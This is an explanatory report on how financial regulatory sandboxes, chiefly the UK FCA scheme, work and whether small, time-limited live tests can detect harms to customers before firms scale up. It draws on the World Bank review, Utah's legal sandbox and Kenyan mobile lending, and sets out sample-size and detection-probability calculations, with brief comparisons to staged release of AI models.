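# What fintech sandboxes show about catching harms before scaling up

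## How a financial regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a new product on real customers, with limits and safeguards, before a wider launch. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, opened the first one in 2016 for financial technology, or fintech. Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, points out that the risks of a new financial service often do not show until the service reaches the market. A regulator that requires proof of safety before launch may therefore never get it, but if it lets every firm in, it may learn of a harm only after customers have suffered it. A sandbox is a compromise that lets a few customers use the product first, in the hope that this reveals any harms in time.

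Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence also face the question of whether harms can be caught before scaling up. In a staged release, a developer makes an AI model available to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to proceed. Gated access restricts a model, or one of its capabilities, to approved users. Both practices rest partly on the hope that a small group will encounter problems before a large one does. Financial sandboxes are formal schemes based on a similar hope, and they have existed for ten years. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe argued in 2023 that a sandbox for AI would help to identify and reduce risks to consumers. Hilary Allen, another law professor, quotes that argument in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) and finds only limited support for it in the record of financial sandboxes.

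### One firm's path through the UK scheme

A hypothetical start-up has built an app for people whose wages arrive irregularly. With the customer's consent, the app reads their bank balance and pays rent and energy bills in instalments, on days when the balance is high enough. Customers should miss fewer bills. The obvious danger is that the app could misjudge a balance and leave someone overdrawn, but it may also pose dangers that nobody at the firm has thought of. The start-up has working software and some funding but no permission to provide payment services.

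A firm in the sandbox must still obtain authorisation or registration before it carries on a regulated activity, even for a test. The FCA warns on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that the scheme is "not regulatory exempt". The sandbox offers the firm a narrower permission and help in getting it.

It begins with an online form. The FCA judges the answers against five criteria, which it explains in *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*:

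- **In scope.** The product must involve or support regulated financial business and serve the UK market.
- **Genuine innovation.** A search of the market should turn up few comparable products.
- **Consumer benefit.** The product should give people or businesses a better deal, and the firm must have considered what could go wrong for them.
- **Readiness.** The firm needs a developed test plan, the resources to carry it out and a way to compensate customers.
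- **Need for support.** A firm whose business fits the existing rules without difficulty, or which already has its own supervisor at the FCA, has a weak case.

The start-up could easily fail the novelty criterion. In *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA tells applicants that it is less likely to support conventional payments models that lack clear differentiation. A firm can also fail the consumer-benefit criterion, because potential harm to consumers, markets or the financial system counts against an application. A product with a visible hazard may therefore never reach a customer, so the sandbox would produce no findings about it.

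FCA staff aim to decide within two to three weeks whether an application can go forward. They don't give detailed feedback on rejected applications, and applicants cannot appeal. Applications that go forward then spend another eight to twelve weeks with a panel of senior decision makers. By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of the 629 applications it had received, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

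Suppose the panel accepts the bill-paying app. The FCA gives the start-up a case officer, who is its main contact throughout the test. The start-up has about four weeks to prepare with the officer's help, mostly by working on the test plan. In its application guide, the FCA asks what hypothesis the firm wants to validate, what results it expects and what it will compare them with. The start-up's hypothesis might be that users miss fewer rent payments than similar people without the app. The firm must also describe its customers and how it will find them, choose its measures of success, and list the main risks with a safeguard against each.

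Because the firm drafts this list itself, harms it doesn't think of may go unmeasured. Somebody will count overdrafts if they are on the list, but six months could pass without anyone measuring whether users stop watching their own accounts once the app takes over. A good case officer may well raise the point if the firm doesn't.

The plan also sets the size of the live test, the limited period in which the firm serves real customers. In its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the FCA promised a "strict limit" on size but also wanted enough customers to yield statistically relevant data. The standards gave three to six months as a suitable length, and firms now normally test for about six. The start-up and its case officer might agree on 500 customers and a cap on the value of monthly payments. They might start with 50 customers, because the FCA invites firms to consider testing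 in stages.

Under the default standards, ordinary retail customers should not bear the risks of the test. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles disputes, and they have access to the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. The FCA may add safeguards to suit the product. Where the law allows, sophisticated customers can agree to limit their claims.

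Firms do not always have to tell customers that they are part of a test. When the FCA designed the scheme, it considered the clinical trial model, in which every participant gives informed consent. Its feasibility paper, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), noted that people who know about a test may behave differently, and that cautious people may opt out, so that the results no longer describe the eventual market. The FCA preferred to agree protections case by case, so the default standards treat telling retail customers about the test as an additional safeguard that some tests may need.

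The start-up must also have an exit plan before the first payment goes out. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains that every firm needs one so that a test can close at any point with as little damage to customers as possible. For a bill-paying app, this means handing control of the bills back to customers with enough notice that no rent goes unpaid when the service stops. The firm must also say how it will handle claims.

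The sandbox team monitors the test while it runs. Afterwards the start-up has three months to submit a final report on its results and what it learned. If it wants to continue, it applies for a "variation of permission", which lifts the restrictions. The firm then graduates, leaving the sandbox with permission to operate in the wider market. It does not have to seek authorisation again, but it must meet the full requirements, including those the FCA scaled down for the test. Whether it meets them is a separate question from whether its product hurt anybody, though a bad test would presumably be relevant to both.

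### The four tools

A firm in the sandbox can use four legal tools. In the first year, the FCA most often used restricted authorisation, a licence that allows regulated business only up to the volumes in the test plan. The FCA scales the entry requirements to the size of the test, which makes them easier for a young company to meet. The FCA noted in 2015 that restricted authorisation under the main financial services statute would not cover payments firms, because they had separate regulations, with a lighter registration regime for small firms. The present scheme offers accepted firms a restricted "authorisation or registration", depending on their activity. The imagined start-up would therefore receive a limited permission under the payments rules.

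A rule waiver lets a firm do something that an FCA rule would otherwise forbid. By law the FCA can grant one only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would fail to achieve its purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law, and in 2015 it could not offer waivers to payment institutions. Waivers can also leave customers less protected. The FCA acknowledged that where it had waived a rule, the compensation scheme would pay only if the firm had breached the general law, for instance through negligence.

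In individual guidance, the FCA explains how it interprets its rules for a particular test. A firm that follows the guidance can be confident that the FCA will not take action against it. The FCA also offers an "informal steer", but firms rely on this at their own risk.

When neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, the FCA can issue a no-enforcement-action letter, promising not to discipline the firm over the test if the firm keeps to the agreed conditions. The letter lasts only as long as the test and does not limit the firm's obligations to its customers.

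The restrictions on a firm's licence and the ceilings in its test plan limit how many people a faulty product can reach. Guidance, waivers and letters deal with the firm's legal position and do not by themselves limit that reach.

### Where the idea came from, and what it was for

The sandbox began as industrial policy. In 2014 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, asked the government's chief scientific adviser how Britain could make the most of fintech. The adviser's recommendations included a regulatory sandbox, according to the government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). In the March 2015 Budget the Chancellor told the FCA to develop a way to try out new products "without the threat of destabilising financial systems or jeopardising consumer protection".

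The FCA's feasibility paper followed in November 2015. The eligibility criteria and default standards came out on 12 April 2016, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2016), a legal news blog, which also reported a speech by the FCA's Christopher Woolard. One of the two challenges Woolard named was how to make sure that the risks of testing did not pass from firms to consumers. Applications opened on 9 May 2016, when the FCA published *Financial Conduct Authority’s regulatory sandbox opens to applications*, with a deadline of 8 July for the first group. (The FCA's own 2017 report puts the opening in June.)

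In the feasibility paper, the FCA listed four benefits it expected from the sandbox, and it later judged the first year against them. The sandbox would reduce the time, and perhaps the cost, of bringing an idea to market. It would make it easier for innovators to raise money. It would allow more products to be tested and so potentially reach the market. It would also let the FCA work with firms to build consumer safeguards into new products. As Allen points out, the first three benefits mainly help innovators, while the work on safeguards does more for the public.

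The FCA did not make discovering harm a separate aim. Safeguards address harms that somebody already suspects, and the FCA set no target for finding harms that nobody suspected. Regulators elsewhere generally did not set one either. Allen reproduces a list of typical sandbox objectives that an international network of financial regulators drew up in 2018. The closest objective on it is a financial system that "manages risks more effectively". The objective about understanding new technologies concerns where regulation may create barriers to entry.

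A sandbox may still find harms, and the FCA expected some learning about risk. The first example in its feasibility paper was an automated investment adviser. A human would check its recommendations before any money moved, so that the firm could see how the algorithm compared with a person. But when a scheme finds harms only as a by-product, the people running it have little reason to record how many were found or missed, which makes its record harder to judge.

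### Schemes that resemble a live sandbox

Several other arrangements have similar names or purposes, but they differ in what they could reveal. A digital sandbox has no customers. The FCA's version, which became permanent on 1 August 2023, gives firms more than 300 synthetic, public, anonymised or pseudonymised data sets for building and testing prototypes, according to its *Digital Sandbox*. The bill-paying start-up could run its software there on thousands of artificial bank accounts and count the overdrafts without putting anyone at risk, but it could not learn how a worried tenant behaves when the app holds back a payment.

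A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to act against a named firm over a specified legal question, provided the firm meets set conditions. The FCA issues these letters as part of a supervised test. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau developed a policy of issuing them on their own, and under that policy it learns about harm only to the extent that the conditions require the firm to report it.

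A general licence exemption goes further by letting a firm operate for a time without a licence. The FCA examined this option in 2015 and rejected it as unfeasible, mainly because European law, which then bound the UK, required many kinds of firm to be authorised. The FCA also noted that customers would generally lose access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme, that its regular powers would not apply, and that some firms might use the exemption as cover for unauthorised business. Australia did adopt a licensing exemption, which the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) includes among its country examples.

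### How far the model spread

The World Bank counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries in 2020, more than half of which were set up in 2018 and 2019. Their tests ran from two weeks to two years, and their consumer protections varied widely. Regulators in energy, telecommunications and health also took up the idea. Markellos, Ennis and colleagues (2024) found 199 sandboxes across all sectors in 92 countries, a quarter of them in the United States, Singapore and the UK.

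Much of the new sandbox activity involves AI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have an AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026. In Britain, the FCA runs a separate scheme called AI Live Testing. Its second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, began tests in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. AI has also become the most common technology among firms applying to the FCA's original sandbox and its related advice service. In *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services*, published in November 2026, the FCA reported that AI featured in 37% of applications in 2026, up from 31% in 2025.

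## What counts as catching a harm, and what evaluators measured

A robo-adviser is software that recommends investments without a human adviser. Such software might ask customers about their age, income, savings and appetite for risk, but never about debt. If a customer has £2,000 to spare and owes £3,000 on a credit card at 25% interest, the software might recommend shares, even though paying down the card would almost certainly leave the customer better off. A sandbox could "catch" this unsuitable advice in several different senses.

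The regulator's staff might notice the missing question in the application and turn the firm away, or make it add the question before the test begins. This is screening, which protects customers but does not need a live test, since an ordinary licensing department could have spotted the same gap. If the firm is turned away, no one finds out whether the refusal was right.

Suppose instead that the staff miss the gap, and the firm starts a live test with at most 200 customers, each investing up to £2,000. If one customer in ten has expensive debt, the flaw can reach about 20 people and £40,000. These caps contain the harm whether or not anybody notices the flaw. But if nobody does, the firm graduates with the flaw intact, and if it then grows to 200,000 customers, the flaw would reach 20,000 people.

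Detection requires somebody to learn from the test that the advice was bad. For example, a qualified adviser might read all 200 recommendations and find the 20 bad ones. Correction before expansion also requires the firm to add the question about debt and the regulator to withhold wider permission until another check shows that the fault is gone. A regulator could detect the fault but fail to ensure it is corrected before expansion, if the final report mentions it and the firm graduates anyway.

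The regulator might also require every robo-adviser in the country to ask about debt. Such a rule would protect customers of firms that never entered the sandbox, so it could do more good than the test itself. But a regulator can change its rules without having found any harm. The World Bank describes how Dubai's financial regulator gave Sarwa, an online investment adviser, a restricted licence, studied how the firm worked, wrote rules to fit it and then granted a full licence. The regulator evidently learned something, but the World Bank does not mention any unsuitable advice or any check for it.

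In this report, a sandbox catches a harm when detecting it leads to its correction before scaling up. Screening and containment are also useful, but a regulator could do both well without learning anything from the live test.

### What would show detection

Good evidence of detection would start with a definition of the harm, written in advance. For the robo-adviser, "unsuitable" could mean any recommendation to buy shares for a customer who pays more than 15% interest on a debt or needs the money within three years. Without a definition, the firm and the regulator can argue afterwards about whether a customer lost money because of bad advice or bad luck. No definition will cover every unexpected harm, so somebody should also read a sample of cases without a checklist.

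The evidence should then include the number of bad recommendations and the number examined. A test report that mentions no problems can be treated as a count of zero only if someone looked for them.

Evaluators need a comparison group to judge whether a product leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be. Software that makes 20 bad recommendations in 200 could still be doing better than human advisers, who might have given unsuitable advice to 30 of the same customers. Some faults are clear without a comparison, such as charging a customer twice for the same trade.

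Somebody also has to follow up after the firm leaves the sandbox. Bad investment advice may do no visible damage until share prices fall or the customer needs the money, which could be years after a six-month test. Follow-up is also the only way to discover what the test missed. If a firm passes its test and the ombudsman later upholds hundreds of complaints about a flaw that was there all along, the regulator has learned something about the sandbox as well as the firm. (Whether a test has enough customers to reveal a rare harm at all is a separate problem.)

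### The strongest study measured money raised

The first statistical evaluation of a sandbox came from economists, mostly at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) asked whether entering the FCA's scheme helped young firms raise money.

The FCA picks firms that it considers innovative, and investors might have backed those firms anyway, so a simple comparison between sandbox firms and other start-ups would mislead. But the FCA admitted firms in five groups, or cohorts, between November 2016 and April 2019. The economists could therefore compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change over the same period at firms that entered later. In late 2017, for example, they could compare a firm from an early cohort with a firm from the fifth, which was still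 outside the sandbox but which the FCA would also eventually choose.

Cornelli and colleagues adjust for each firm's usual level of fundraising and for market conditions in each quarter, then attribute the remaining difference to the sandbox. This is reasonable only if early and late entrants would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no sign that firms were already pulling ahead in fundraising before they entered.

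The FCA had accepted 118 firms, but the economists' main sample included 56 because they removed large groups such as Lloyds and HSBC and firms with incomplete records. Entering the sandbox increased the amount of capital a firm raised by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. It also increased a firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, about half the usual 6.1%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox, gave almost the same results.

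The extra funding came in the first quarter after entry, too early for investors to have seen the results of a six-month test. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance certified a firm's quality to investors, and some firms might be tempted to present it to customers as an endorsement. The researchers also credit the guidance from case officers, because firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. Neither explanation depends on what happened to customers during the test.

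The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that firms that entered the sandbox were more likely to survive and that they produced more patents.

None of these results measures harm to customers. The capital a firm raises reflects what investors expect to earn from it, and a patent protects an invention whether or not it is good for the people who use it. Survival could rise even while harm did, though it seems more relevant than capital or patents because a firm that collapses can strand its customers and a firm with money in the bank can afford to compensate them. If the robo-adviser earns a commission on every fund it recommends, unsuitable recommendations bring in revenue and customers who don't recognise bad advice won't leave, so the harm helps the firm survive. Better detection could also lower survival, because a sandbox that was very good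 at detecting harm would sometimes find a product too dangerous to continue, and the firm might close.

Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that sandboxes were too new for anyone to evaluate their effects on financial stability or on consumer surplus, the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

### What regulators reported about themselves

The World Bank's 2020 review covers many more schemes in much less depth. It draws on interviews, published documents and two surveys. The World Bank ran one of the surveys in early 2019 with CGAP, the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, which works on access to financial services. They asked regulators why they had set up sandboxes, how they protected customers and what had resulted from the tests. About 31 authorities in 28 countries replied.

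Half of the regulators surveyed reported changing their rules, but the World Bank and CGAP describe this answer differently. The World Bank says live testing "resulted in" the changes. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, which reports preliminary results from 28 regulators, says they came "in relation to sandbox testing and similar initiatives", which could include advice desks that never test anything on a customer. CGAP also looked at public information about nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal rule changes, though it acknowledged that sandboxes might influence regulators informally or slowly. Some policymakers told the World Bank that open conversation with firms deserved the credit. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that live tests change rules.

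It is even weaker evidence about harm, because many of the changes seem to have been meant to permit something new. In Malaysia, the currency exchange platform MoneyMatch used its sandbox test to try facial recognition for checking customers' identities remotely. It graduated from the sandbox in June 2019, and that December the central bank proposed requirements for digital identity checks. In Kenya, the capital markets regulator used a test of a lending platform, Pezesha, to draw up guidelines for crowdfunded loans. Both regulators may have learned about risks during the tests, but the World Bank does not trace either change to harm to a customer.

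Another answer in the survey comes closer to showing whether sandboxes corrected harmful products. Only 7% of regulators, or about two of those surveyed, reported that a sandbox had led to a change in a firm's business model. The figure doesn't show why the models changed, and a regulator might not count a small but important repair, such as an extra question about debt, as a change in business model. Still, the figure would probably be higher if sandboxes often forced firms to rethink dangerous products.

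The survey has more evidence on containment. About 70% of the regulators with sandboxes had safeguards for customers, such as limits on the number of clients or transactions. CGAP reasonably sees this as a sign that regulators take consumer protection seriously, but nearly a third reported no such safeguards. Having a safeguard also does not show how well it worked when something went wrong.

The World Bank says that no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm. Many of the sandboxes were new and their tests small, so there may have been few complaints to record. But it is hard to believe that no customer was dissatisfied. Complaints may have stayed with the firms, and the World Bank suggested surveying customers after tests. Its ten sample indicators for judging how a sandbox operates include applications, time to market, graduations, investment and new customers.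 None of them counts customers who ended up worse off, although the review elsewhere recommends using data on grievances and claims.

### The claim that evidence is scant

Opponents of sandboxes have emphasised this lack of evidence. In *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, a fact sheet for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry writes that there is "scant empirical evidence" on whether fintech sandboxes have met their goals or helped anyone besides the firms inside them. The claim is Hilary Allen's, and 15 of the fact sheet's 16 footnotes cite her 2025 article, so the fact sheet is not independent support for her scepticism.

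Skerry's fact sheet opposes two bills in the US Congress, one of which would create AI sandboxes in financial services, and some of its argument fits the British scheme badly. It defines a sandbox as an exemption from certain regulations, whereas the FCA requires authorisation even for a test. Other points apply better to Britain. Sandbox firms are not typical of the market, and a regulator that relies on them to explain their technology may become too sympathetic to them. Skerry also notes, following Allen, that regulators face limits on sharing what they learn. This is a fair complaint about transparency, but it complicates the argument from scant evidence, because the public record may be thin even where tests found harms.

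Supporters have drawn more favourable conclusions from the same record. The World Bank says sandboxes can offer "unmatched benefits to the policy maker" when a decision about rules needs evidence from real use, though it adds that cheaper schemes often achieve the other benefits. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that sandboxes could become a crucial tool for gaining the benefits of financial innovation. Both were writing in 2020, so they were not responding to Allen or Skerry, and their findings do not rebut most of the criticism. The evidence on funding is good, but it concerns benefits to firms, which Skerry already excludes. Rule changes would count as a wider benefit if CGAP had been able to confirm more of them.

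The two sides also disagree about what a sandbox is for. The World Bank considers it a gain when a regulator understands a new product better, even if the test revealed no harm. Skerry worries that the regulator gives up its independence to get this understanding. Better data on customers would show whether regulators ever learned about harms, but it would not settle that dispute.

### Utah counted complaints

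One sandbox outside finance did publish figures on harm. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court began letting selected organisations offer legal services in ways that professional rules normally forbid, for example with owners or advisers who are not lawyers. It defined the harms in advance. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists them as a client getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise legal rights "through ignorance or bad advice", or buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

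Participants had to report how many services they delivered, and the office published this number alongside the complaints. The earliest figures below are from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. The 2022 figures are from Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022), and the latest are from Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*.

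| Total up to | Services | Complaints | Related to harm | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3,000 | about 3 | 2 | 1,500 |
| June 2022 | about 23,350 | 11 | 6 | 3,892 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 14 | 9 | 8,468 |

The January 2024 figures are inconsistent. Cornett and colleagues repeat the office's rate of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, which would fit 19 complaints, but 14 complaints would make it one per 5,444. They also put complaints at less than 0.01% of services, when 14 complaints come to about 0.018%. These errors are small, and complaints were rare by any of these figures.

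January 2024 was also the last month with a full report. The office took the archive off its website in early 2025 and has since posted a narrower set of figures. In another part of the evaluation, Cornett and colleagues (2026) estimate that the scheme produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. The total could be positive even if some clients were seriously harmed. It may also matter that the evaluators work for IAALS, whose 2019 proposal was the main model for Utah's scheme.

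Utah's record is better than anything in the World Bank's review, because it has a definition of harm, a count and a denominator. Its main weakness is that it relies on clients to complain. Someone who loses a legal right through ignorance is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category of service in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. Even clients who recognise a problem have limited reason to report it, since the office warns on the complaint form that it will not help them resolve it.

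The complaint rate can therefore fall without services getting safer. Between June 2022 and January 2024, participants delivered almost 53,000 more services, and the table shows only three more complaints. Quality may have improved, but the mix of work also changed in those months. Business, military and immigration services overtook wills, and some of the new clients may have been less willing to complain to an official body.

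The overall rate is also weak evidence about the newer kinds of provider, because lawyers, their employees or software that completes forms under a lawyer's supervision delivered about four-fifths of the services. The published totals do not break down complaints by type of provider, but if all nine harm-related complaints had concerned the 13,932 services from non-lawyers, the rate for those services would have been about one in 1,550. The figures include no services from the riskiest models, because the only organisation authorised at the highest level of innovation withdrew before it served anyone.

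The rate also can't be compared with that of ordinary legal services because, as Cornett and colleagues note, nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for them. One harm-related complaint in 8,468 could therefore be better or worse than the rate at conventional law firms. Utah defined and counted harms, which the BIS study did not do, but Utah lacked that study's comparison group and longer follow-up.

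Utah's office also looked for harm directly by auditing the quality of three organisations' services, and found no material or substantial harm. Such an audit can reveal mistakes that clients would never notice, but three is few when the court had authorised 51 organisations. In response to criticism that relying on complaints was too passive, the court began requiring participants in March 2023 to send surveys to their clients. It acknowledged at the time that it had "very little data" on whether the reforms were benefiting consumers. A survey reaches clients who would never file a complaint, though it still depends on their recognising a bad result.

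The Utah Legislature took another approach in a separate sandbox law that covers other industries. Within 30 days of leaving the sandbox, a firm must submit a report listing any complaints, legal action and incidents of harm to consumers. The firm must report harm even if no customer has complained, but it can list only the incidents it knows about, and the deadline comes too early for harms that take years to appear.

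## What a small, short test can and cannot detect

Suppose the bill-paying start-up finishes a six-month test with 500 customers, and neither the firm nor the FCA knows of anyone who was harmed. How reassuring this is depends on how rare the harm is, how long it takes to appear and who the 500 customers were. The calculations below use simple probability and invented figures to illustrate the first two factors.

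### How many customers it takes to see one case

Call the chance that the app harms any one customer p, and the number of customers n. Each customer escapes with probability 1 − p. If what happens to one customer has no bearing on the others, they all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the app harms 1 customer in 1,000, the chance that none of the 500 test customers is harmed is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the test would probably miss the harm. The start-up would need about 3,000 customers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The table gives the chance that a test contains no cases.

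| Customers harmed | Test with 50 | Test with 500 | Test with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 74% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate, p, when none of the n customers in a test came to harm. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives its exact value as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

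For 500 customers, both versions give 0.6%. A product that harmed a larger share of customers than that would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a case of harm. But if the firm then grew to 200,000 customers, a 0.6% rate would mean 1,200 people harmed.

The bound also assumes that somebody looked for cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked and for how long.

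Another assumption is that customers come to harm independently. A robo-adviser might put all its test customers into similar shares. If prices rise throughout the test, nobody loses money, however unsuitable the advice, and 500 customers reveal little more about a market fall than one customer would. (Linked failures across several firms are harder still to see in a test of one.)

### Telling a harmful product from an ordinary one

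Some tenants miss rent payments whether or not they use the app, so one missed payment during the test is little evidence that the app caused harm. Suppose 1% of similar tenants would miss a payment without the app, and the app raises the figure to 2%. In two groups of 500, the start-up would expect ten customers and five people in the comparison group to miss a payment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

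Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and want an 80% chance, or "power", of recognising a real difference. These standards enter the usual approximate formula as the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With harm rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% takes about 2,300 people per group, or 4,600 in total. With only 500 in each group, the start-up would detect the doubling about a quarter of the time. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so subtler harms need much larger tests.

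Medical researchers do run studies on this scale. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the plan for a study of liver problems among people given an inhaled painkiller that regulators had already approved. The researchers chose a sample of 1,250 patients, a number they thought they could recruit within two years. If none of those patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added two comparison groups, one of similar size and one of 10,000 patients.

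A fintech start-up would struggle to do the same. FF News, a fintech news site, reported research in which sandbox firms had trouble finding willing customers. The FCA also demands both a small test and statistically relevant data, and these demands conflict when a harm is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 customer in 1,000, the firm must expose 3,000 people and expect three of them to suffer it. Capping the test at 500 customers would limit the damage more but make the harm harder to detect.

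### Harms that take longer than the test

Now suppose that the app will eventually harm 1% of its customers, but that the harm appears on average 24 months after they join. If a harm that is still hidden is equally likely to surface in any month, the delays follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The share of harms that have appeared t months after customers join is:

1 − e^(−t/24)

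A six-month test shows 22% of the eventual harms if everyone joins on the first day. If customers join at an even pace throughout, the share falls to about 12%, because many have had the app for only a few weeks when the test ends.

Among 500 customers, about five will eventually be harmed. If the harm appeared immediately, the chance of seeing no cases during the test would be less than 1%. With the delay, that chance is about 33% if everyone joins on day one and 56% if they join at a steady rate.

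Recruiting another 500 customers on day one would reduce the 33% to 11%. Following the original 500 for three years would reduce it to 2%. For slow harms, keeping in touch with test customers after graduation therefore makes more sense than running a bigger test.

The exponential assumption overstates how much harm a short test can detect, because it allows some harm to appear on the first day. Many financial harms can't appear until a loan falls due or a customer makes a claim.

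### Mobile lending in Kenya

Mobile phone loans in Kenya show how long harm to customers can go unmeasured. The Commercial Bank of Africa and the mobile operator Safaricom launched the first large service, M-Shwari, in November 2012. Software decided who could borrow, using records of people's phone use and mobile payments. *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) describes a 30-day loan with a 7.5% fee. A borrower who did not repay in time got another 30 days and another 7.5% fee on the balance.

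The bank discovered its own losses quickly. In the first few months, 6.1% of its lending was in default by the usual 90-day measure. It had initially scored borrowers on how they repaid small advances of phone credit, and it then built a new scorecard from the behaviour of M-Shwari customers. By the end of 2014, when 2.8 million people had borrowed, the published default rate was 2.2%.

The effects on borrowers took longer to emerge. In early 2017, more than four years after the launch, CGAP and FSD Kenya, which works on access to finance, surveyed more than 3,000 Kenyans by phone with the central bank and the national statistics office. By then, about 7 million people had used digital loans. Gubbins and Totolo (2025), in *Digital Credit in Kenya*, report that about half of the borrowers had repaid a loan late and 12.5% had defaulted on one. They think the true rates were higher, because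 people are ashamed to admit paying late or defaulting. To repay, one borrower in five had cut back on food and 16% had borrowed more. In a parallel survey in Tanzania, summarised in CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution*, about half of the borrowers had also repaid late, and 31% had defaulted.

The bank's 2.2% and the survey's 12.5% can both be right. The bank measured the share of its loan book in default at one time, while the survey counted people who had ever defaulted with any digital lender. M-Shwari's customers had taken about seven loans each by the end of 2014. If 2% of loans went bad, independently of each other, the detection formula (with loans in place of customers) gives a customer with seven loans a 13% chance of at least one default. Real defaults are not independent, but the example shows how a lender can have a low default rate on its loans while a much larger share of its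 customers have defaulted at least once.

M-Shwari began before regulatory sandboxes existed, so it was never tested in one. A six-month test would have revealed late payment, which was common and could begin on day 31. A test of 500 borrowers could also have revealed skipped meals if anyone had asked about them. These findings took so long mostly because measurement was delayed. CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* acknowledges that for years nobody had the data for a clear picture of the risks.

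Other harms did take time to appear. The bank reported defaulters to a credit bureau about 120 days after the loan. If 500 people had taken their first loans evenly over six months, only those who borrowed in the first two months could have been listed by the end. The consequences came later still, because the record lasted five years and most banks wanted listed borrowers to settle the debt and buy a clearance certificate for about $22. Gubbins and Totolo cite a count of 2.7 million people with negative listings, 400,000 of them over loans of less than $2.

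The survey does not show that digital loans left Kenyans worse off overall. It did not compare how often borrowers and similar people without digital loans skipped meals, and some borrowers might have skipped meals without the loans. *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?*, a paper from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that people with digital loans were more likely than other borrowers to be in arrears in all five countries surveyed, including Kenya. That may be because digital lenders attract people who were already short of money.

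The loans also had benefits. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that qualifying for M-Shwari raised the share of people who borrowed from any source by 11 percentage points. Most of the increase seems to have come from credit they could not otherwise have had.

Kenya began regulating digital lenders after the survey. Its central bank has taken licence applications from them since March 2022, following concerns about high costs, aggressive debt collection and misuse of personal data. It had licensed 281 by October 2026, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024) shows that the default rate still rose from 10.7% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2024, though these figures cover borrowers of every kind.

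### Biases that more customers do not cure

A larger test reduces the role of chance, but it gives the wrong answer more precisely if the test differs from the eventual market.

Early users often differ from later ones. M-Shwari's first customers were more likely than other Kenyans to live in cities, to be above the poverty line and to already have a bank account. Suppose a product harms 0.1% of customers like these and 2% of everyone else. If each group makes up half of the eventual market, the overall rate will be just over 1%, but a test that recruits only early adopters will give an estimate of about 0.1%, however large the test is. The FCA expects firms to find their own test customers and says these should be appropriate for the intended market, but a young company will naturally start with the people who are easiest to reach.

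Early results can also look worse than long-run results. In CGAP's analysis of more than 20 million Tanzanian loans, first-time borrowers were much more likely to default than returning ones, so a test with only new borrowers could overstate the long-run default rate.

A firm can reduce this bias by recruiting the people it would normally leave out. The Commercial Bank of Africa did this in an experiment with M-Shwari customers whom its software would have rejected. As a group they proved twice as risky, but the bank found a way to identify safer borrowers among them and could offer credit to another million people.

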